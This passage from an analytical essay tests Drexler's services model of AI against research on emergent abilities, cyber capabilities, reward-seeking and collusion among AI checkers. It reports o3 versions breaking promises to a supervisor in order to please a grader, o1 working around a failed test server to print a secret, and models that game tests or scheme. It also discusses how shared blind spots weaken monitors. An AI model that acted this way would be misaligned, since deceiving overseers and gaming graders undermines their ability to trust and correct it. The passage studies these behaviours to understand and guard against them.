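Such a safeguard limits the service, because the weaker model handles the requests it flags, but it leaves Fable 5's weights unchanged. The protection therefore depends on flagging the right requests. If the safeguard misses a dangerous request, the user gets the full model, and if it flags a harmless one, a legitimate security researcher gets worse help. Someone might also split a suspicious job into parts that look ordinary, as with the phishing emails that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

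### Whether the bound belongs to the system or the weights

People who locate the bound in the whole system can point out that banks already rely on general intelligences. A clerk can write poems and could probably learn to commit fraud. The bank limits what clerks can sign, records what they do and requires a second person for large payments, rather than looking for clerks who are incapable of these things. On this view, asking whether a set of weights is bounded makes no more sense than asking whether a clerk's brain is. The weights do nothing until someone runs them, and what they can do then depends on the tools, data and permissions around them. Even the filtered biology models fit this account, because they lacked the knowledge only until someone gave them the text. Drexler similarly argued in his report that restricting resources and information at a system's boundaries constrains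 what it can do.

People who locate the bound in the weights can reply that the system is the part most likely to change. The bank may add web search next month and payments the month after, and each addition removes a limit without anyone retraining the model. Another customer may run the same model with no limits at all. If the weights are public or stolen, safeguards like Fable 5's don't come with them, but missing knowledge stays missing until someone trains it back in. Harmful dispositions are also in the weights. Emergent misalignment shows that they can appear far outside the job a model was trained for, and a model with goals that crossed tasks could pursue those goals in every role. Unlike a clerk, who works in one branch at human speed, a model can also work in thousands of places at once.

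The system view is more useful to a company deciding what to deploy. With no tools and a short conversation limit, BankHelper is a bounded service in most of the ways Drexler cared about, even though it runs on a model that can write software. Its main remaining risk is what it tells customers.

But the two answers are connected, because how strong the system's limits need to be depends on what the weights can do. Ordinary software is enough to separate BankHelper from the payment system if the model can't get around it. A better model may need stricter permissions and closer monitoring to do the same job, so a bank that upgrades its model every few months would have to recheck its limits each time. The owner of the old translation network could improve its translations without such checks.

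## Capabilities found after training rather than specified before it

A bank that upgrades the model behind BankHelper has to recheck its limits because not even the developer has a complete list of what the new model can do.

Drexler recommended specifying the desired behavior before building a system. A team that builds a translation service this way writes down the languages, the kinds of text and the error rate it will accept, then builds the system and tests it on a sample of such texts. The developer of a general model works in the opposite order. It trains the model on a broad objective, then explores what it can do, and customers keep exploring after release.

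### An objective without a list of abilities

Pretraining lowers a single number, the average of −log *p* over the training text, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1/10 to near certainty. It has learned to add, but the average has fallen by only about 0.00002. Developers usually quote this number to two or three decimal places, and they can tell from it that a model has improved but not what it has learned.

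The standard historical case is GPT-3, which could do many tasks after being shown a few solved examples in the prompt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) points out that pretraining doesn't explicitly include these tasks, and that researchers probably don't know the full range of tasks a model can do this way.

Researchers also misjudged the limits of such models. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much computation.

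### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose similarly at 68 billion. If dangerous abilities appear in this way, testing one model does little to predict whether the next will have them.

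Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has *L* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and errors are independent. It then gets the whole task right with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. For a task with 20 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
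|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Accuracy per step can rise steadily from 80% to 95% while success on a 20-step task goes from about 1% to 36%. A small test exaggerates the jump. If a model's true success rate is 1.2% and the test has 100 problems, there is about a 30% chance that it solves none of them, and the ability then seems to appear suddenly in the next model.

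Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the sudden jumps became smooth curves. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest versions beat chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model picks the right option from a list.

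Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, partly because jumps also occur on tasks with no chain of steps. Later work supports their view in some cases. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, on two large collections of exam questions, models improved noticeably only after their pretraining loss fell below a certain point, even under scores that give partial credit. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition from different random starting points. Even under a continuous score, the models clustered into successes and failures, so two runs of the same training procedure can end with different abilities.

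For many purposes the all-or-nothing score is also the right one. An attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a server hasn't broken in. The rise from 1% to 36% is therefore a real change in what the model can be used for, even if the underlying improvement was smooth. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's argument is more useful for forecasting, because anyone who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted the change, though they would have had to choose the task beforehand.

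### Forecasting an ability that somebody has named

Partial credit was not enough for good forecasts. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where predictability is lost in multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the log-probability of the correct answer closely tracked training computation for about 90% of questions. When they restricted the probabilities to the listed options, this was true of only 40%, because the score then also depended on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that raises the right option's probability from 10% to 20% can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one if it also raises a wrong option's from 5% to 25%.

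In 2025 the prospects for predicting task performance from scale looked poor. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them. On the others, scores fell with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly or showed no clear trend. Small differences in setup could also change the result, as when one test of common sense gave a clean trend for one research group and an irregular one for another.

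Forecasts have since improved. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple and fitted a simple rule:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*<sup>*α*</sup>

Here *Q* is accuracy on a test, *C* is training computation, and *A* and *α* are constants for that test. If accuracy is 20% at some level of computation and 40% at ten times that level, the rule predicts about 59% at a hundred times. Its average error was about two percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used for the fit. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to models that already scored at least five points above chance, so it describes how an ability grows once it is visible but doesn't predict when it will appear.

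*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces such rules with a network trained on the records of earlier models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, come closer to detecting an ability before it shows in test scores. They run an expert's written solution through a model and check, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps. Their forecasts across an 18-fold range of computation had about half the error of earlier methods.

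Researchers can now predict progress fairly well on many tests over modest ranges. But even the best methods need a named task, and Patel and colleagues' method also needs worked solutions to it. Forecasts based on pretraining computation also leave out gains from later training and longer reasoning.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

Elicitation is the work of finding out what a finished model can do, using prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. In an early success, Wei and colleagues found that LaMDA solved more math word problems when the prompt led it to write out intermediate steps. A tester who had asked only for final answers would have underestimated what the same model could do.

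A failed test therefore shows at most that one combination of prompt, tools and budget didn't work, and a few attempts may not be enough to show even that. A model that fails all of ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The capabilities a test finds can depend as much on the model's token budget as on the prompt. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, this Anthropic model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached the limit, so the institute expects better results with a larger budget.

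The institute first reported that the model couldn't complete a second simulation, an attack on industrial equipment. It later reported that the version Anthropic had released to selected partners succeeded in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI describes that version as much stronger than an earlier one that some testers had used. A low score can therefore also become outdated while a developer is still improving a model.

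A test can also overstate what a model would do elsewhere. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. On published problems, a model may recall the solution from training. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often exploit loopholes in tests, which can inflate their scores, and more often recognize when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests could have a dangerous ability that the tests miss. A sound test gives a lower bound on ability at the tested task, and the real level could be well above it.

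### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, as a general-purpose model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that they "did not explicitly train" it to find and exploit software flaws. They attribute this ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently.

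Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read, run and modify the code. Many copies worked in parallel on different files. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The roughly one thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

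Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws was a bigger surprise than its ability to find them. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and have a working one the next morning.

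The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let selected companies and open-source developers fix their software before similar models became widely available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons for this restriction.

"Did not explicitly train" does not mean "did not expect". Anthropic already tested its models regularly for hacking ability, so it was surprised mostly by how much that ability had improved. The ability also did not depend on the model's knowledge of poetry or chemistry. Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements make the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. A specialized repair service of the kind Drexler pictured might therefore have acquired much of the same hacking ability.

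Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI accepted that this was a major advance.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were searching much harder. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a flaw may be much easier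 than finding it in a large program. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

If that is right, some of the ability people discovered in April had been available for months in models they were already using, but nobody had paid for enough attempts to find it.

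### Doing a task once and doing it every time

Elicitation is meant to find the best a model can do, but a customer also needs to know how often the model will do it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

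For one question, suppose a model is right *c* times out of six. If someone picks four of the six answers at random, the chance that all four are right is

C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%. At least one of any four answers is certain to be right, but the chance that all four are right is only 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiply these chances across the four variants, so a perfect score for a group requires 16 right answers out of 16.

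The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that required all 16 answers to a question to be right. The gaps between models were also wider on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter measure, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. Refusals to answer account for about four points of Claude's shortfall. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have scored only about 70% on the stricter measure. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions.

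More reasoning mostly made models more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon could already solve at least one question in nearly every group, and more reasoning raised its score on the stricter measure from 63.1% to 80.5%. It helped much less with errors in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

These figures don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. The questions aren't trivial for people either. Individuals answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even after the researchers had removed questions that too many people missed.

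Whether a model's best or typical result matters more depends on the use. Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in 30% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The typical result matters more to a bank, which couldn't offer a service that fails 70% of the time.

### The reply from the services side

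A defender of the services view can accept all this and answer that an ability becomes a service only when someone offers it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build exploits and didn't sell that ability to the public. It did much the same with the next model. According to Anthropic's system card, the public gets the model with its safeguards, as Claude Fable 5, while a small number of trusted partners get it with relevant safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. Drexler's separation of function from implementation fits this arrangement well.

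The bank can also write its specification after the model exists. It needs to know whether BankHelper gives correct answers about frozen cards, and it can test that on real customers' questions, asking each one several times and in several wordings. If about 300 randomly chosen questions produce no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is below 1%. The bank doesn't need to know whether the model can also prove theorems, because exploring its other abilities won't improve this test.

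This is a good answer for reliability at the bank's own task but a weaker one for abilities outside it, because a developer can withhold a dangerous ability only after somebody has found it. Anthropic knew to test for hacking, but nobody can draw 300 random questions to test an ability nobody has thought of, and passing the bank's test reveals almost nothing about such an ability. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still respond to a late discovery by adding a safeguard or withdrawing the service, but if it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies.

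## Whether language models are services, tools or agents

An undiscovered ability is less dangerous in a model that has no inclination to use it. People disagree about whether language models can have inclinations of their own, partly because they disagree about what kind of thing a language model is.

### Characters, libraries and ordinary machines

In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that GPT-3 was neither an agent nor a tool in the usual sense. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction whatever the text is about, so janus compared the resulting model to the laws of physics, which govern both a mouse and a falling rock but have no goals for either. A model can likewise continue a villain's speech or a saint's, and any goals in the speech belong to the character.

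Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed this idea in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot can play without picking one. If the user asks for the object several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different one each time, and each will fit its earlier answers. Shanahan and his coauthors think a chatbot similarly has no fixed character, only a range of characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. They warn that a chatbot playing someone afraid of being shut down could do real damage if it can send email, whether or not it feels any fear.

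Owen Cotton-Barratt's *On the future of language models* (2023) treats a model as a distillation of what a civilization knows, not of one person's mind. Since such a model learns by imitating human writing, Cotton-Barratt expected its ability to level off near the human level unless developers added something, such as software that breaks up tasks or fine-tuning that selects for success. The models that proved new theorems in 2026 are no longer pure imitators. They had plenty of this fine-tuning, so they don't contradict the forecast.

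In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and to remain a tool that people can control with monitoring, restricted access and emergency stops. They also doubt that anyone would give an AI system much power before it had proved reliable in less important work.

### Systems without drives

Before AI, every intelligence people knew came from biological evolution. Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that this has shaped our intuitions about intelligence. Animals that didn't try to survive left few descendants, so a drive to survive underlies much of what animals do today. But developers select models for how well they perform tasks, so on this view a model can plan skillfully for a client without any such drive.

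Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, cites Drexler and puts some of the blame on the word "goal", which covers both the permanent drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, temporary targets of software. Boudry adds that language models will "just sit there impassively" if nobody asks them anything. That is true of the weights, but it is weak evidence, because a chess program also does nothing until someone starts a game, and then it plays to win. The surrounding software determines when a model runs, and an agent's software may call the model every few seconds for days.

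A more serious difficulty for Drexler's argument is that reinforcement learning is also a selection process. It strengthens whatever tends to earn a good score, rather than selecting for survival or reproduction. His reasoning about animals therefore raises the question of what reinforcement learning favors.

### The pressure toward agents

Gwern Branwen predicted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools which only give advice would lose to systems that act. Branwen argued that customers would pay more for a system that does the whole job, because having a person read the advice and carry it out is slow and expensive. Branwen also argued that a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think should become more capable than one that can't. He therefore expected agents to outcompete tools even in work that seems to need only answers.

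The argument about demand has held up well, since agents' accounts now send most of the tokens on OpenRouter. The argument about learning also fits the success of reasoning models, which learn through practice how to use their computation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a stronger version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training a system to succeed at hard problems also trains it to behave as though it wants things, because solving hard problems requires persistence and finding ways around obstacles. One of their examples is a security test of OpenAI's o1. The model had to retrieve a secret from a server that had failed to start because of a mistake the testers made. It found a way to start the server with an added command that printed the secret.

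A defender of the services view can accept all of this. A system can persist at a task without having a goal that outlasts it, and Drexler always expected people to build agents. By late 2026 OpenAI offered both ChatGPT and personal agents called Dots, which can send email and make purchases through a subscriber's accounts. A company can use the same weights in either kind of product, so whether a product is a tool or an agent depends largely on the software around the model.

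### The question on which the services model depends

Comprehensive AI Services needs an answer to a narrower question: does training on many tasks produce motives that cross tasks?

The same base model can power a translation tool, a programming assistant and a shop's chatbot. If training has given it only a large stock of skills, and each prompt calls up the relevant ones, the three products can have separate aims despite sharing weights. But if training has also given it a motive that operates in every role, a new prompt will change its task but not that motive. Drexler's bounds on each task would then constrain only part of what determines the model's behavior.

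A language model has a motive, in the sense used here, if some aim predicts what it will do across tasks that otherwise have little in common, whether or not it has feelings. Experiments on emergent misalignment have shown that training a model on bad examples can give it a bad disposition that spreads well beyond those examples. Finding that ordinary training for ability had a similar effect would be stronger evidence against the services model.

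### How o3 responded to beliefs about its grader

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, usually a program or another model that scores each attempt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one motive that a model might have across tasks, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model that tries to score well usually behaves the same way as one that tries to help.

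The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by fine-tuning copies of a model on invented documents about what the grader rewards and what users prefer. The documents dealt with matters of style that don't affect whether a program works, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewards double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy writes more double quotation marks than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

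They could have put these claims in the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer. The documents avoided this problem by looking like ordinary training text, such as news articles, style guides and a transcript of a company meeting that presents double quotation marks as a matter of OpenAI's values. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of this material.

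The documents also had to describe opposed preferences, because when they described only one party's preference in early experiments, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They tested every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law on three matters of style, using 36 fine-tuned copies of each version. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Their preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

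A further experiment replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish the programming task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed this. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

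| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column compares odds, because differences in percentage points get squeezed near 0 and 100. If *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the two rates, the ratio is

[*r*<sub>1</sub>/(1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>)] / [*r*<sub>2</sub>/(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>)].

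This ratio is about 68 for the late version (6.69/0.099). In one transcript the researchers selected, that version wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?" about an honest admission of failure. It concluded that the grader wouldn't, so it made the promise, which it then broke.

The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the documents about a ruthless grader didn't make it much more dishonest. Documents about an honest grader made it far more honest. This is encouraging if developers can build graders that reliably reward honesty, but the good behavior might disappear once the model believes the grader rewards something else. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

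This also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about giving AI power gradually. A model that behaves well in response to signs that it is being scored could pass every trial in less important work, but its record would be weak evidence of how it behaves when nobody is checking.

### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit flaws in their scoring. For one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

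Later versions of o3 might absorb the documents better, which could widen the gap even if their motives hadn't changed, as long as they had leaned toward the grader from the start. The researchers considered this and several other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the trend. The trend was clear on short programming problems and in the promise-breaking test, but weaker on two of the other main tests, one of them a set of realistic programming exercises.

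vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 with the same method and didn't find it. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the two results could both be right. Olmo 3 is an open model, and its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent versions of o3, so outsiders can't rerun the o3 experiment.

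All of this concerns unreleased versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that customers used. Released models provide some related evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the work by Højmark and colleagues, cites Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. But a model can be aware of a grader and still ignore its preferences.

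For the services model, the biggest gap is that nearly all the tests involved programming. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, and point out that a model might think about graders when it programs and about users when it chats. They found the same motive in cases ranging from quotation marks to broken promises, but didn't test whether it also operates when the model translates a novel or answers a complaint about a parcel.

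### Why varied training might favor a general motive

A trait can spread during reinforcement learning even though the grader never looks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the share *p* of attempts that show a trait changes by

Δ*p* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w*<sub>avg</sub>

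Here *z* is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, *w* is the weight that training gives the attempt, and *w*<sub>avg</sub> is the average weight. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader. These succeed 60% of the time, the others succeed 50% of the time, and training weights attempts by their success. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.016, and the average weight is 0.52, so the share of attempts that include this reasoning rises by about three points, to 23%. It rises even if the reasoning doesn't help attempts succeed and just tends to occur in longer, more careful ones. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked real changes in language models.

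How common a trait is at the start also matters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a related rule for how fast a behavior's log-odds, *L*, change during training:

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κηgπ*(1 − *π*)

Here *π* is the behavior's current share of attempts, *g* is its advantage in score, and *κη* is a constant for the training method. The factor *π*(1 − *π*) is 0.25 for a behavior in half of all attempts and about 0.01 for one in 1% of them, so the same advantage changes the rare behavior's share roughly 25 times more slowly. A companion equation, with the constant fitted on a single run, predicted gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

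Pretraining still has a lot of influence because it determines which habits are common enough for reinforcement learning to amplify quickly. This also makes the simulator view easier to reconcile with the agent view. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats motivations as high-level features that a model uses to simulate a persona. Pretraining could supply thousands of characters, and reinforcement learning could then favor the kind that scores well.

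Neither equation explains why a general model should be at more risk than a specialized one. The variety of its training might explain this, if varied training gives more practice to strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward, than to strategies that work on only one task. Researchers are starting to build tools that could help test such ideas. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

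Training on a variety of tasks could favor general habits over tricks that work on only one task. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training steps. If all of them go to one task, a trick specific to that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards both get 10,000 steps of practice. If the developer spreads the steps evenly over 1,000 tasks, each trick gets 10 steps, while the habit can still get all 10,000. This assumes that the habit transfers perfectly between tasks and the tricks don't transfer at all, so the real difference will be smaller.

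A system that only plays Go has little to gain from a general habit of pleasing graders, because it always faces the same scoring rule and can learn good moves without representing a grader. If it did develop a motive to please one, that motive could affect only how it plays Go. A general model is trained under thousands of scoring rules, and whatever it learns about pleasing graders carries over to every product built on it.

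Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that a single goal for all contexts may have an advantage because training reinforces it in more situations. Seeking reward works nearly everywhere, but so does trying to do what the user means, wherever graders reward it. Seeking reward wins out only if the model learns it more easily or if it scores better, which should happen mainly when graders make mistakes. OpenAI reports that training on beneficial traits also improved behavior outside the training domains. Varied training could therefore give a general model a good motive across tasks, which developers would much prefer to no motive at all.

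The o3 experiment can't show whether variety has this effect, because it compares early and late versions of the model from one run, and the later ones had more training of every kind. To test this, researchers would need to train two copies of one base model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, one on a single task and the other on many. They could then instill opposed beliefs about the grader and test both copies on work that neither had practiced. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports related work with agents trained on one or more tasks in sequence, using more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments.

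### A recurring motive and a shared project

Even a motive that appears in every task needn't connect the tasks. Two salespeople at different shops may both want a bonus, but neither gains when the other gets one. Similarly, if a model cares only about its score on the current task, its translation and programming services would have the same motive but no common plan. Drexler's picture of bounded services could then still hold in some form, because each service would work on its own task, though it might cheat to raise its score.

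The services picture would be much harder to defend if a model sought reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights so that it could pursue a goal later. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish such a model from one that seeks reward for its own sake, because both follow the grader while it has power over them. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect the second kind, which is simpler. A schemer, meaning a model that behaves well in training only to serve a long-term goal, needs extra reasoning about when to stop cooperating. If the model never uses that reasoning during training, it may lose it.

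That reason gets weaker as tasks get longer. A model that trains on month-long projects has to protect its plans, keep useful resources and avoid interruption to score well at the end. It would then regularly practice much of the reasoning needed to pursue a long-term goal, even though each project is still one task for one client.

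## What follows when many services share one base model

If a model acquired a long-term goal of its own, other AI systems checking its work might catch it. Drexler relied on such checks in his 2019 report. He expected developers to have several systems propose answers and others criticize them, so a deceptive answer would succeed only if the critics went along with it.

In section 20.3, Drexler lists conditions that make it easier or harder for AI systems to collude. Collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, with "shared histories and objectives", when a few of them can succeed without the rest, when they face the same kind of decision repeatedly and can see what the others do, and when all of them know this. Large numbers, diversity, one-off decisions and ignorance of the wider situation make collusion harder.

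Suppose the online shop uses one prompt to answer customers and three more prompts, to the same base model, to check the answers for false promises about refunds. All four services share a history because they come from one training run. They also count as few for this purpose, since any disposition to deceive in the model's weights is present in every copy. The shop can still arrange some of Drexler's other conditions. It can start each check in a fresh conversation, show the checker a single answer, and leave out what will happen to the verdict. These steps make it harder for the copies to coordinate without reducing their similarity.

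Drexler also considers a worst case in which nearly isolated superintelligent systems infer that others like them exist and decide to cooperate in deceiving people. He replies that such systems would also correctly infer that systems unlike them exist, including adversarial judges, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. That reply is weaker when a few base models underlie most services, because a checker that guessed it was reading an answer from a copy of itself would often be right.

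### Three checkers

Copies can also make the same mistakes without colluding. Suppose each of the shop's three checkers misses 10% of the wrong answers. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so 10 out of 10,000 wrong answers reach customers. If they always miss the same ones, all three miss 10%, so 1,000 reach customers, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

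Real checkers fall somewhere between. Suppose that on a fraction *ρ* of the wrong answers the checkers behave as one, and on the rest they are independent. If *n* checkers each miss a share *m*, the share that all of them miss is

*M* = *ρm* + (1 − *ρ*)*m*<sup>*n*</sup>

With three checkers, a *ρ* of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.1% to about 1.1%, slightly worse than with two independent checkers. Adding seven more checkers lowers the rate only to about 1%, because no number of checkers can bring it below *ρm*. Drexler wrote that, in a suitable design, adding more untrustworthy components can make a system safer. Under this formula, adding more soon stops helping if the components share even a few blind spots.

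### People whom every system fails

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this kind of overlap in systems that make decisions about people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For the three checkers, this ratio would be 1 if their misses were independent and 100 if their misses were identical.

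The first experiments tested the effect of sharing training data. Models trained on German credit records and US census data predicted different things about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. Either all the models learned from the same individuals, or each learned from different individuals drawn from the same population. Sharing the data generally raised the ratio but hardly changed the models' error rates, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect. The overlap was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so a standard fairness test could miss it.

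Bommasani and colleagues used photographs of celebrities to train one classifier to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. Classifiers built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, failed on the same people less often, relative to chance, than classifiers trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that CLIP's broad training kept the classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. The classifiers' failures overlapped more when CLIP's weights stayed frozen than when fine-tuning changed them all.

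Tests on text supported the same conclusion, but a method that left 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as full fine-tuning. The number of shared weights is therefore a poor measure of how alike two services will be.

### Wrong answers that different models share

The shop could buy its checkers from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much difference that would make by comparing the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

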